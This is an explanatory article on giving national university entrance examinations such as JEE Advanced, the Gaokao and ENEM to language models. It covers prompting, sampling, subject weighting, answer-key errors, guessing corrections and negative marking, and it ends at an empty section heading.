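# National university entrance examinations as tests of language models: how to run them, and what the scores mean

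## What entrance examinations are and why language models are given them

A national university entrance examination is a test that school leavers across a country sit under common rules, and that universities use to decide whom to admit. It ranks candidates because there are fewer good places than people who want them. China had 12.9 million registered candidates in 2026 (Zou, *12.9 million register for 2026 gaokao*, 2026). Most of them will get in somewhere, but the admission rate for bachelor's degrees was only 36.51% in 2024 (Caixin Global, *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam*, 2026). In recent years researchers, companies and newspapers have given these examinations to language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to predict what comes next, and have reported the marks as a measure of what the models can do.

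Examination setters write each item (one question, with its answer key and its marks) for people of about the same age who have followed the same syllabus, not for language models. They choose its difficulty to spread those people's scores out, because an examination on which everybody scored full marks would be useless for ranking, however good its questions. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes how China's setters spend two months a year in a sealed compound writing about 490 new questions, which they try out on recruited students until the scores fall into a normal distribution. "Easy" and "hard" on such an examination therefore mean easy and hard for an eighteen-year-old working under a time limit.

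### Three examinations

India's JEE Advanced is the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. According to the official notice, IIT Roorkee's *JEE (Advanced) 2026*, candidates sit two compulsory three-hour papers on the same day, at a computer, in English or Hindi. Only the top 250,000 or so from an earlier exam, JEE Main, may enter, and nobody may try more than twice. Each paper divides its questions equally among physics, chemistry and mathematics, as Arora, Singh and Mausam note in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023). In the papers they collected, every question was objective, meaning that a marker can check the answer against a key. Candidates pick one option, pick several, or enter a number. Careers360 counted 108 questions and 360 marks in the 2026 exam.

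The Gaokao, China's exam, mixes objective questions with open responses, such as worked solutions and essays, that someone has to judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, describe two streams. Everyone takes Chinese, mathematics and English; science candidates add physics, chemistry and biology, and humanities candidates add politics, history and geography. Both streams are marked out of 750. Top-tier universities require more than 600, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Almost 13 million Chinese students sit gruelling university entrance exams* (2023). Candidates compete within their own province, as NDTV's *Country On Pause, Traffic Diverted, Police On High Alert* explains, so the same total can count for more in one province than in another.

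Brazil's ENEM is used for university admission, for certifying that people have finished secondary school, and for checking how good the schools are, according to the official notice from Inep (2026), the federal institute that runs it. Candidates answer four tests of 45 multiple-choice items, 180 in all, and write an essay in Portuguese. They take languages, humanities and the essay on the first day, and natural sciences and mathematics a week later. Inep scores the multiple-choice tests using item response theory, a family of statistical models that account for which questions a candidate got right as well as how many.

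### How a model sits an examination

A model works from a prompt, the text (and sometimes images) that the tester gives it, and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tester therefore has to turn an exam paper laid out for human readers into a prompt. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, did this with Korea's entrance test within two hours of its release in November 2025. They typed out all 46 mathematics items, with the formulas in LaTeX code. Their instructions told the model to work through the problem in steps and put its final answer in a box on the last line. The answer had to be a whole number, from 1 to 5 for multiple-choice items and from 0 to 999 for the rest. A prompt like this, with no solved examples, is called zero-shot, while a few-shot prompt shows the model some solved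 questions first.

The tester also sets the sampling temperature. Before each token, the model computes a score *z* for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time, so a second run will mostly repeat the first. Higher temperatures make the runs differ more. Researchers have not agreed on a value for exams. Pyeon and colleagues used 0, as did Arora and colleagues for their main runs. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise between stability and variety. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used 0.3 for multiple choice and 0.6 for open responses.

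In step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, the model writes out its working before it answers, so that the working becomes part of the text from which it produces the answer. In 2023, models had to be asked to do this. When Arora and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, GPT-4's score on JEE Advanced questions rose from 0.309 to 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a solved example as well lowered the score to 0.292, which they attributed to the difficulty of correcting conceptual errors by example. Many newer models reason at length without being asked, and some have a setting for how much they reason. When Pyeon and colleagues raised this setting for GPT-5 on the Korean exam paper, its score rose from 82.6 (38 of 46 answers right) to 100, but it used four to five times as many tokens.

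Testers also differ in how many attempts they give the model. OpenAI's team tuned its multiple-choice method on one exam of a pair and then ran the other exam once, which is close to what a human candidate gets. Self-consistency allows more attempts, because the tester samples several answers to the same item and keeps the most common one. If eight samples give B four times, C twice, and A and D once each, the tester submits B, although the model produced it only half the time. Voting helps when the wrong answers are spread across different options but hurts when they agree. With eight samples, GPT-4's score on the JEE Advanced questions rose from 0.350 to 0.389. Its score rose from 0.473 to 0.618 on items with one correct option but fell from 0.448 to 0.410 on items with several.

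The same model scored 0.309, 0.350 or 0.389 on the same questions, depending on how the testers asked them. Models can also take longer than candidates are allowed in the exam hall. In the Korean study, Kimi K2 Thinking took 565 minutes over the paper. The researchers had worked out a fair allowance of 152 minutes from the time candidates get, and the model lost most of its score when they counted only the answers it gave within that limit.

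### From Todai Robot to JEEBench

The idea of giving entrance examinations to machines predates modern language models. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the "Todai Robot" project, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai and named after the Japanese short name for the University of Tokyo. In *The impact of A.I. on education*, Arai and Matsuzaki (2014) say its purpose was to find out which intellectual skills people still had an advantage in. More than half a million school leavers took the national multiple-choice test each year, and the University of Tokyo admitted the top 0.5%.

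The robot was a collection of separate programs. The mathematics program translated each sentence of a problem into a logical formula and combined these into a single formula in the language of set theory. It then rewrote that formula as a statement about real numbers, which a known algorithm called quantifier elimination can solve. The program solved about half of the exam problems that could be translated this way. In 2013 the whole system took a mock national test that people had first annotated for it, and scored 387 out of 900, against a human average of 459.5. The preparatory school that supplied the test judged this score good enough for 404 of Japan's 744 private universities.

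Progress had stalled by late 2016, when the Japan Times (2016) reported that the latest results were nearly the same as the year before's, still short of what the University of Tokyo required, and that the team would turn to other work. *The Limits of AI* (Kuwahara, 2018) reports that the final system was in the top 20% of students in their last year of school, without understanding what it read. It composed essays by picking sentences out of textbooks and Wikipedia, arranging them and polishing the result, and these essays were better than most students'. Arai seems to have been more worried about the students than impressed by the system, and she went on to develop a reading test for schoolchildren.

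Deep learning then improved on part of the earlier result. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that a system built by a team at the telecoms company NTT, working with the project, scored 185 out of 200 on the 2019 national English paper. The system reached 154 using XLNet, a general-purpose language model of the time. The other 31 marks came from methods the team had built for particular question types on that exam, such as spotting the sentence that does not belong in a paragraph.

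OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams in its March 2023 technical report. The report lists results on more than thirty tests, most of them American and many with an estimated human percentile. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math, around the 89th percentile. Some gaps between scores are odd. For example, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, but only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is for younger pupils.

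Within months, two benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) applied the idea to entrance exams in Asia. GAOKAO-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 2,811 questions from the exam papers of 2010 to 2022, of which 1,030 needed a human marker. The better version of GPT-4 earned 447 out of 750 in the sciences and 485 in the humanities, well below the roughly 600 needed for a top university. The researchers scaled up these totals from its scoring rates (marks earned divided by marks available). JEEBench, by Arora and colleagues, was harder still. It has 515 problems from the JEE Advanced papers of 2016 to 2023. GPT-4 with self-consistency scored highest, at 0.389, while GPT-3 scored 0.122 and random guessing would score about 0.105. On samples of 50 questions, GPT-4 solved more than 80% of the high-school items in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, but about 20% of the JEEBench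 mathematics.

Leading models now score near the top of such exams.

### The case for using them

Researchers can write benchmarks to order, but supporters of using entrance examinations instead make five claims for them, each of which can be tested.

The reason researchers rely on most is that the questions are new every year. A model released before the exam cannot have trained on that paper. The questions are also kept secret, and in Korea the setters live in isolation for about 40 days before the exam, without electronic devices. But a new question can still resemble an old one, and secrecy can fail. Itabira Online (2025) reported that Inep annulled three ENEM questions in November 2025 after reports that similar ones had appeared in a YouTube broadcast days before the exam. ENEM is exposed to leaks because it uses item response theory, which requires trying the questions out on people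 in advance. Even a new paper therefore needs checking for contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data.

Exams also come with expert-written questions and official answer keys, so researchers don't have to write questions or argue about which answers are correct. The keys are enough for grading objective questions but help much less with open responses, which make up more than a third of GAOKAO-Bench. The experts are skilled at writing questions that distinguish between students, but whether questions that do this well also distinguish between models has to be tested.

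The fourth claim is that these examinations avoid translation errors. Many benchmarks outside English are translations, but the Gaokao is written in Chinese and ENEM in Portuguese, so a low mark cannot be due to poor translation. It could still be due to errors made when converting the paper into a form the model can read.

Finally, entrance exams have human candidates, so a model's mark can be compared with theirs. ENEM is unusually good for this, because Brazil publishes every candidate's anonymized answers, together with a questionnaire on their social background. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used these data to compare models with different groups of students. On other exams, a model's percentile or rank can depend heavily on who the other candidates are. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam for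 lawyers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts the objection by Martinez (2023) that this percentile came from people who sat the exam in February in Illinois, many of whom had failed it the previous July. JEE Advanced has the opposite bias, because every candidate has already qualified through JEE Main, so a middling rank there is a strong result.

### Three readings of a score

If a model earns 90% on one of these exams, the most modest interpretation is that it answered these particular questions well enough to get that score. To support this claim, a tester needs to show little more than the prompts, settings, replies and marking. The claim would hold even if the model had memorised the exam paper.

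A stronger interpretation of a high score is that the model knows the syllabus. A single paper samples only a small part of what a candidate has studied, and examiners can rely on it because they have long experience of how students' knowledge of one topic relates to their knowledge of others. To support the same conclusion about a model, one would want papers from several years, results by topic, and good reason to think the model had not seen the questions before. The test should also include the questions that are awkward to use. JEEBench omits every problem with a diagram, about 40% of the original papers, so even a perfect score on it would leave much of the physics and chemistry untested.

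A model's total score is weak evidence that it reasons like a strong student, though newspaper headlines tend to suggest that it does. One would have to look at the model's working, and at whether it fails where students fail. The findings so far are mixed. Lei and colleagues tested models from 2024 on that year's Gaokao and found that scoring rates hardly followed the difficulty of the questions, and that models did about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first. In 2025, Pyeon and colleagues found a much more human pattern: the models averaged between 93 and 97 on the Korean items worth two or three marks, and 71 on those worth four. The two studies used different exams, models and measures of difficulty, so neither result refutes the other. Locatelli and colleagues compared answers directly and concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Brazilian model MariTalk resembled no group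 of Brazilian students.

This third reading faces an objection that is older than the testing of machines. Arai and Matsuzaki conceded at the outset that critics had always said entrance exams measure knowledge and skill in particular fields rather than general ability. If the critics are right, a high mark does not establish general reasoning ability in a student either.

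## Choosing the papers and keeping the subjects in balance

All three readings depend on which questions the model answered. Exam setters decide how many questions each subject gets. A tester who converts the papers for a model can accidentally change the balance between subjects, because some questions are much easier to turn into text than others.

### From exam paper to items

India keeps its exam papers in an official online archive, from which Arora and colleagues took the JEE Advanced papers for JEEBench. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, used the same archive to build a benchmark for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used exam papers from 2019 to 2025, starting there because they wanted the questions in both English and Hindi. Other archives are incomplete. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, collected papers from the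 entrance exams for Greece's universities and for its model and experimental schools. The school exam files for 2015 were missing or corrupted, and some papers from 2014 and 2018 had no solutions.

The choice of years can change the score. Arora and colleagues note that JEE Advanced was easier in 2017 than in other years, and that GPT-4 did much better on that year's exam, which raised GPT-4's average.

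The tester then splits each paper into items. Mukherjee and Ghosh tried automatic tools first, but these failed on matching questions and on changes of layout from year to year, so they drew a box around every question by hand. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work for 200 Chinese high-school papers from 2026. Their software finds the text and figures on the page and recognises the characters, and a language model then sorts the result into questions, options and answers. The language model also repairs small recognition errors, but it could change text that was correct, so people compare the finished questions with the original papers, looking mainly at formulas and at the facts needed for a solution.

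Even the number of items in a set depends on how you count them. *BLUEX v2* (2026), drawn from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, has 395 questions but 919 subquestions. mmJEE-Eval has 1,460 entries but only about 730 different questions, because the English and Hindi versions of a question are separate entries. It has 200 entries for 2023, for example, while Arora and colleagues count 102 questions in that year's exam. On the 2025 questions, GPT-5 got both versions right or both wrong 89% of the time, so the second version adds little information. A margin of error calculated as if all 1,460 entries were separate questions would be too small.

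Formulas need special care. In a PDF, an exponent is just a small raised character, and ordinary copying can turn x² into x2. LaTeX avoids this by spelling out the structure, with x^2 for the square and \frac{a}{b} for a fraction. Mukherjee and Ghosh measured how much a bad conversion lowers scores by giving models the 2025 questions as text only, extracted in two ways. GPT-5 answered 27% correctly with text from EasyOCR, a text-recognition program that garbles mathematical notation, and 61% with text from Gemma 3 27B, a model that reads symbols better. Neither version had the diagrams, so the 34-point difference comes from the transcription. A milder fault of this kind would be hard to notice, because the score would not be as implausibly low as 27% is for GPT-5.

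Giving the model a picture of the question avoids converting it to text, but the model then has to read the question itself. One question in mmJEE-Eval asks for a limit involving logarithms to base *e*. The small model InternVL3 8B copied the bases as 6 and 8, swapped the order of two functions and took the limit at the wrong point. It answered 6 instead of 0.5. Mukherjee and Ghosh attribute this to errors in concepts and in applying them, but the model had misread the question before it started to solve it.

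### What happens when the diagrams go

JEEBench leaves out the roughly 40% of questions that had diagrams, because the models that Arora and colleagues tested took only text. That upset the exam's equal split between subjects, since physics and chemistry questions have diagrams more often than mathematics questions do. If the 40% is accurate, the original exam papers had about 860 questions, or 286 per subject, and JEEBench kept about 83% of those in mathematics, 55% in chemistry and 43% in physics. Mukherjee and Ghosh kept the images, and their questions are split almost equally between the three subjects.

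| Subject | Items in JEEBench | Entries in mmJEE-Eval | GPT-4's best overall run on JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 156 | 492 | 0.463 |
| Mathematics | 236 | 492 | 0.308 |
| Physics | 123 | 476 | 0.449 |
| All | 515 | 1,460 | 0.389 |

The same thing would happen with other exams. In LiveK12Bench, 617 of 772 mathematics questions are text only, compared with 65 of 396 physics questions. A text-only version would be 56% mathematics and 6% physics. Images are common in school exams. At least one appears in 56% of the questions in *BLUEX v2* and in 45% of the 141,320 in *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a collection of school exam questions.

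The effect on JEEBench's headline score is easy to work out. The published 0.389 is an average over items, so each subject counts in proportion to the number of questions it has left:

(156 × 0.463 + 236 × 0.308 + 123 × 0.449) / 515 = 0.389

If each subject counts for a third, as it does on the real exam, the result is higher:

(0.463 + 0.308 + 0.449) / 3 = 0.407

The model did worst in mathematics, and mathematics has the most items, so the published average understates its performance on a balanced paper. The difference of 0.018 is nearly half of what GPT-4 gained from self-consistency. (Both figures are average item scores, not exam marks, which also depend on the value of each question and on negative marking.)

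Weighting subjects unequally can also give equally good models different overall scores. Suppose one model scores 0.9 in mathematics, 0.8 in chemistry and 0.7 in physics, and another scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, both average 0.8. With JEEBench's mixture of subjects, the first gets 0.822 and the second 0.778, and a reader would probably conclude that the first was better at science.

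Anyone can redo this calculation if the scores for each subject are public, but reweighting can't restore the missing questions. The 0.449 for physics comes only from questions that can be put into words, and equal weighting gives those questions more influence without making them more representative of the subject.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) shows how diagrams can make a model look weak in a subject. The exams select doctoral students rather than school leavers, but the problem is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points lower in electrical engineering than in computer engineering, and Grok 4 scored 8 points lower. But 61% of the electrical engineering questions needed a figure, against 23% of the computer engineering ones, and once the researchers allowed for this, the subject made no detectable difference.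 On questions without figures, all four models tested scored between 80% and 87% in both subjects. On questions with figures, they scored 11 to 29 points lower.

Testers can keep the diagrams in several ways. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad typed out the text and attached the figure as a separate image. Mukherjee and Ghosh supplied an image of the whole question, although by their count only 30% of entries needed one. Kyriazi and colleagues were testing models that read only text, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro describe each image and then checked the descriptions by hand. This keeps the question in the set, but the description gives the model information that a candidate would have to get from the figure, such as that two lines are parallel.

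The worst choice is to keep a question but leave out its diagram. When Mukherjee and Ghosh did this with the 2025 questions, GPT-5's score fell from 79% to 63%.

### Fixing the answer key

An official answer key is the natural choice because candidates' marks depend on it. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad had one for every question. But Mukherjee and Ghosh found that some JEE Advanced papers came without one, and Kyriazi and colleagues took their university exam solutions from a federation of private tutors.

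To make up for the gaps, Mukherjee and Ghosh collected six answers to each question, one from the official key where it existed and the others from five coaching companies that publish solutions every year. They accepted an answer if more than 60% of the sources agreed on it. All six agreed on 1,326 of the 1,460 entries, or 90.8%. No answer passed the threshold on 30 entries, which they checked by hand, following the official key if there was one. Most of these disputes were about numerical answers, where the official key accepted a range and the companies gave a single value or a narrower range.

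Voting is good at catching typing errors but less good at settling the range of acceptable answers, since 0.162 may be acceptable even if five companies print 0.16. On a physics question about the kinetic energy of a pendulum bob, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated 0.162 joules. Mukherjee and Ghosh agree that the calculation is right, but they marked the answer wrong because their key was 0.16. Arora and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 0.01 of the key, so they would have marked this one right. A key for numerical questions needs to include the tolerance as well as the number.

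The coaching companies may not be fully independent either. A company that publishes its answers after the official key comes out has good reason to consult the key, so agreement among six sources could be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Wrong keys and high scores

A few errors in the answer key hardly matter while models do badly. Suppose 2% of the keyed answers are wrong, and a model's mistakes never match them. If the model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, and the key's errors are spread evenly, its measured score is 0.98 × *p*. A model that answers 40% correctly scores 39.2%, and almost all of its lost marks come from its own mistakes. At 98% correct, the measured score is 96.0%, and about half of the apparent errors are errors in the key.

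Errors in these keys also distort comparisons between models. A model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 98% of the time, but with these keys it would appear to make only a quarter fewer. A perfect model would score 98%. A model that scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the key's wrong answers, which might mean that it had seen the key.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem can get. Physicists reviewed questions from physics benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They examined 152 such cases from three sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, and found that the model was wrong in four. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers, or software that failed to recognise a correct answer. In UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate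 questions, 18 of 22 cases had a flawed question or a wrong reference answer. After the reviewers removed the flawed questions and changed the grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on a sample from that set rose from 83% to 92%.

That rise should be treated with some caution because the reviewers examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed. Removing questions from that group will tend to help GPT-5.6-Sol more than its rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of it on the UGPhysics sample before the corrections and 1.2 points behind afterwards, although the new grading method may also have contributed. The answer keys of a national exam probably contain fewer errors than these, since thousands of candidates have a reason to dispute mistakes. But a tester who copies the keys from a third party loses some of that protection.

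Researchers often check only the questions that models get wrong, because this saves a lot of work. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 36 models on a set of teaching questions and found that about 10% of the items were missed by at least 31 of them. On inspection, these items had ambiguous wording or several defensible answers, and the researchers dropped them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that such a check misses questions where the answer key is wrong and every model happens to match it, which inflates scores.

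*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a more systematic way to decide what to recheck. It fits a curve for each item, showing how the chance of a correct answer changes with a model's ability. On a sound item, that chance should approach 100% for the strongest models. Items whose curves level off well below that are the first to get human review. The method needs no new model runs once the answers to each item are available, and it improves as stronger and more varied models take the test. Many of the errors it found came from labels copied from an earlier dataset without checking.

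Using a model to check the questions carries a different risk. *MDK12-Bench* used GPT-4o to screen 4.2 million questions for consistency, correctness and clarity, and kept 0.6 million. A model that can't solve a hard question may mistake its correct answer for an error, so a filter like this could remove the hard questions that the benchmark most needs.

The safest time to throw out bad questions is before any model has seen them, because the models' answers then can't influence the choice. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad reviewed all 440 of their questions in advance, excluded seven that were ambiguous or incomplete, and published their question numbers.

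### Topics and tasks that drop out

A set can have the right number of physics questions and still leave out half of the subject. In the Iranian exams, all 38 electronics questions have a figure, but only 2 of the 20 on signals and systems do. If questions with figures were excluded, the electrical engineering paper would contain no electronics, and its average score would not show this.

A tester has to label the questions by topic to see such gaps. Arora and colleagues break JEEBench down by topic, and Wang and colleagues built a tree of topics from the official syllabus and trained a small model to assign questions to it. Labels also help in making a shorter test. *GenExam* (2025) includes a reduced version, sampled within each topic to keep the mix of topics about the same.

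Topic scores are imprecise because each topic has few questions. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad had 19 to 50 questions per area. They put the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points either way and chose not to test the differences. Kyriazi and colleagues' set of school entrance exams has nine physics questions. Gemma 4 scored 75% on them and Qwen3 69%, a difference of about half a question.

GAOKAO-Bench is uneven in a similar way. Of its 2,811 questions, 1,418 (50.5%) are single choice, 28.0% are open-ended and 7.8% are fill-in-the-blank. Most of the rest are passages with several multiple-choice questions attached, with each passage counted as one entry. Politics has 320 multiple-choice questions and physics has only 64, though physics carries more marks on the real exam. The shortage of physics questions may again be due to diagrams, which the models of 2023 could not read.

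Zhang and colleagues avoided JEEBench's weighting problem by multiplying each subject's scoring rates by the marks it carries, so a subject with few questions still gets its proper share of the 750 marks. But this makes some questions very influential. The set has only nine open-ended chemistry questions, which determine 50 marks of the science total, between five and six each on average. GPT-4's 35% on those nine questions went into its total as if it measured all the written chemistry in the Gaokao.

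Some tasks are missing from these sets. GAOKAO-Bench has no listening questions, though listening is normally part of the English exam, and its English score is still scaled to the full 150 marks. GPT-4 scored 93% on the multiple-choice English questions, so the scaling in effect credits it with understanding speech at the same level. Kyriazi and colleagues left out the Greek language essays because there were no official answers to mark them against, and *BLUEX v2* also excludes essays. The resulting scores may measure the remaining tasks well, but they are not directly comparable with human candidates' totals, which include the essay.

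Science candidates may also have to sketch a graph or complete a circuit diagram, which a model that produces only text can at best describe. *GenExam* tests drawing separately by asking image-generating models to produce diagrams from exam-style instructions. Practical skills are even harder to test. A model can earn full marks on a written question about a titration by knowing the procedure and doing the calculation, without showing any of the skill that a laboratory exam would assess.

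### What a dataset description should state

A reader who sees "80% on JEE Advanced" needs to know which papers the questions came from, how many questions each subject had in the original, and how many were kept. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad's description is a good example. For each subject area, it gives the official number of questions, the number kept from each year and the number with figures. A reader can use those counts to work out how far the set differs from the exam.

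The description should also state what counts as one item, including whether translations and subquestions count separately. Mukherjee and Ghosh answer a long standard questionnaire about their dataset, and most of their answers are informative, but they describe each entry as a unique exam question even though each question appears in two languages.

Testers should give a reason for each exclusion, ideally with question numbers, and say whether they made it before or after seeing any model's answers. They should also give the source of the answer key, the tolerance on numerical answers and how they settled disputes. The report should show whether the headline average is weighted by item, subject or marks, and list the subject scores beside it so that others can weight them differently. If part of the exam is missing, such as listening or the essay, testers should state how many marks it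 carries. A model that scores 90% on a paper with a fifth of its marks removed has earned 72% of the original marks, and its performance on the removed fifth is unknown.

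## Question types, guessing and negative marking

Blind guessing succeeds fairly often on some types of question and almost never on others, so a model's score depends on the exam's mix of question types. If the exam has negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers but not for skipped questions, the score also depends on which questions the model skips.

### What each type asks for

JEE Advanced has five types of objective question. On a single-correct item, the candidate picks one of four options, so a random pick is right a quarter of the time. The options also help a candidate who knows part of the answer. One JEEBench question asks for the percentage error in measuring the depth of a well and offers 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%. The exact answer is 15/16 of one percent, but any estimate between 0.6% and 2% is closest to the right option, 1%. If the question is an equation to solve,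 the candidate can substitute each option into it.

Sometimes the correct answer can be guessed from the options alone. The sample question on the first page of Arora and colleagues' paper describes a stick leaning on a wall and asks for a ratio and a force. Two of the four options have the same ratio, three have the same force, and only the correct option has both shared values. Question setters often write wrong options by changing one part of the right answer, so the right answer can be the option that most resembles the others.

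A multi-correct item has one or more right options out of four. Candidates don't know how many, so finding one right option doesn't rule out the others. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such questions amount to checking each option separately. There are 15 ways to choose at least one option, so a random choice gets the full set right one time in 15. Partial credit raises the average score from guessing. JEEBench gives 1 for the full set, 0.25 per right option for an incomplete set, and 0 if any chosen option is wrong. Random choices average 0.144 under this rule.

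Integer items have no answer options, and JEEBench puts their chance score at zero, which is a little low. One chemistry question lists eight compounds and asks how many have a certain structure, so the answer must lie between 0 and 8, and a random guess has one chance in nine. Decimal items ask for a number to two decimal places. A guess is very unlikely to be right, though the odds depend on how much error the tester allows.

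Matching items have two lists and four options, each giving a complete set of pairings. The chance score is again 0.25, and elimination is easy because one known pairing may rule out two or three options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) removes this help from medical questions in which each option stands for a set of statements, by making the model list the correct statements itself.

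The scores in this table are from 2023, and the marks are from the 2025 exam.

| Type | Items in JEEBench | Chance score | GPT-4 with self-consistency | Corrected for chance | Marks if right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-correct | 110 | 0.250 | 0.618 | 0.491 | +3 / −1 |
| Multi-correct | 186 | 0.144 | 0.410 | 0.311 | +4 / −2, with partial credit |
| Integer | 82 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.293 | +4 / 0 |
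| Decimal | 137 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | +4 / 0 |
| Matching | not separate | 0.250 | – | – | +4 / −1 |

### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales a score *s* so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect paper gets 1. If *c* is the chance score, the corrected score is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Without a correction for guessing, scores on different question types can be very misleading. GPT-3 scored 0.291 on single-correct items and GPT-4 scored 0.293 on integer items, but the correction lowers GPT-3's score to 0.055 and leaves GPT-4's unchanged. GPT-4 also seems much better at multi-correct items (0.410) than at integer items (0.293), but nearly all of that difference disappears after correction.

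The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two, so the correction subtracts too little. The questions also differ between types, and the ones with decimal answers may be harder. Measuring how much the options help requires asking the same questions with and without them.

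### The same questions without their options

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without the options visible during reasoning. The larger models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options. A strict matching program marked the free-form answers, so part of the gap may come from correct answers that it rejected because they were in an unexpected form.

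Random guessing accounts for some of the rest. A model that answers a share *a* of questions correctly without options, and guesses at the others when given *k* options, should score *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, so guessing among four options should raise its score to about 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options. Raman and colleagues found that the reasoning models worked out an answer and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases where they needed the options to get the question right.

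*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports newer results for 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Removing the options lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 and the best score from 0.91 to 0.77. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for chance gives 0.55 for the average and 0.88 for the best, so guessing could explain most of the drop in the average but only a small part of the drop in the best score. The strongest models seem to use the options in some more useful way than guessing.

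On other questions, weaker models gain more from answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions, with and without options. All 12 did significantly worse without options, and the gap between small and large models was narrower with them. Guessing alone would tend to narrow the gap, because weaker models have more questions left to guess at. The subject may also matter, since recognising the right diagnosis in a list is easier than recalling it, whereas many of Raman and colleagues' questions needed a calculation.

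Studies disagree about whether the question format changes the ranking of models. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on two sets of questions and found that several moved up or down significantly when they had to write their own answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found lower scores but an identical ranking on 150 questions about the news, though testing only six models left less room for changes. I expect the ranking on an entrance exam to hold across formats when models' scores are far apart, but it may not when they differ by only a few points.

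Converting a whole exam to free answers isn't practical. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, because many made no sense without the options or had several acceptable answers. The new format can also add difficulties. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) hid the options and asked models to write a program that computed the answer, which disadvantages a model that cannot code.

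Using the options can be a legitimate way to answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options without the question, and GPT-5 still got 56% right on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed at the missing question, the guess matched its meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple-choice exams are meant to test these skills, and good students use them too. A model that uses the options has still earned its mark on the exam, but the mark doesn't show that it could have solved the questions without them.

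### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns *g* marks, a wrong one loses *l*, and a blank earns nothing. If the candidate's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). On a single-correct item with +3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 1/4. A random guess among four options is right with probability 1/4, so its expected score is zero. A candidate who can rule out even one option does better on average by answering.

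By the same rule, candidates should never leave a matching item blank. With +4 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold for guessing is 1/5, and a random pick earns a quarter of a mark on average. Candidates should also answer every integer and decimal item, because wrong answers there lose no marks.

Multi-correct items are much riskier. Take one with two right options, and suppose a candidate picks one of the 15 possible combinations at random:

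- 1 combination contains exactly the two right options and earns +4
- 2 combinations contain one right option and nothing else, and earn +1 each
- 12 combinations contain a wrong option and earn −2 each

When two options are right, a random choice averages (4 + 2 − 24) / 15 = −1.2 marks. The average is −0.2 with three right options and −1.6 with only one. JEEBench's own scoring has no penalties, so the same random choice averages +0.1 when two options are right.

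With partial credit, the candidate must also decide how many options to choose. Someone who is sure of A and considering B is guaranteed +1 for choosing A alone. If B is wrong, adding it lowers the mark to −2, a loss of 3. If B is right and completes the set, the mark rises to +4, a gain of 3, so B is worth adding when its probability is above one half. If B is right but another right option is still missing, the mark rises only to +2, and B needs a probability above three quarters.

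### Telling the model the marking scheme

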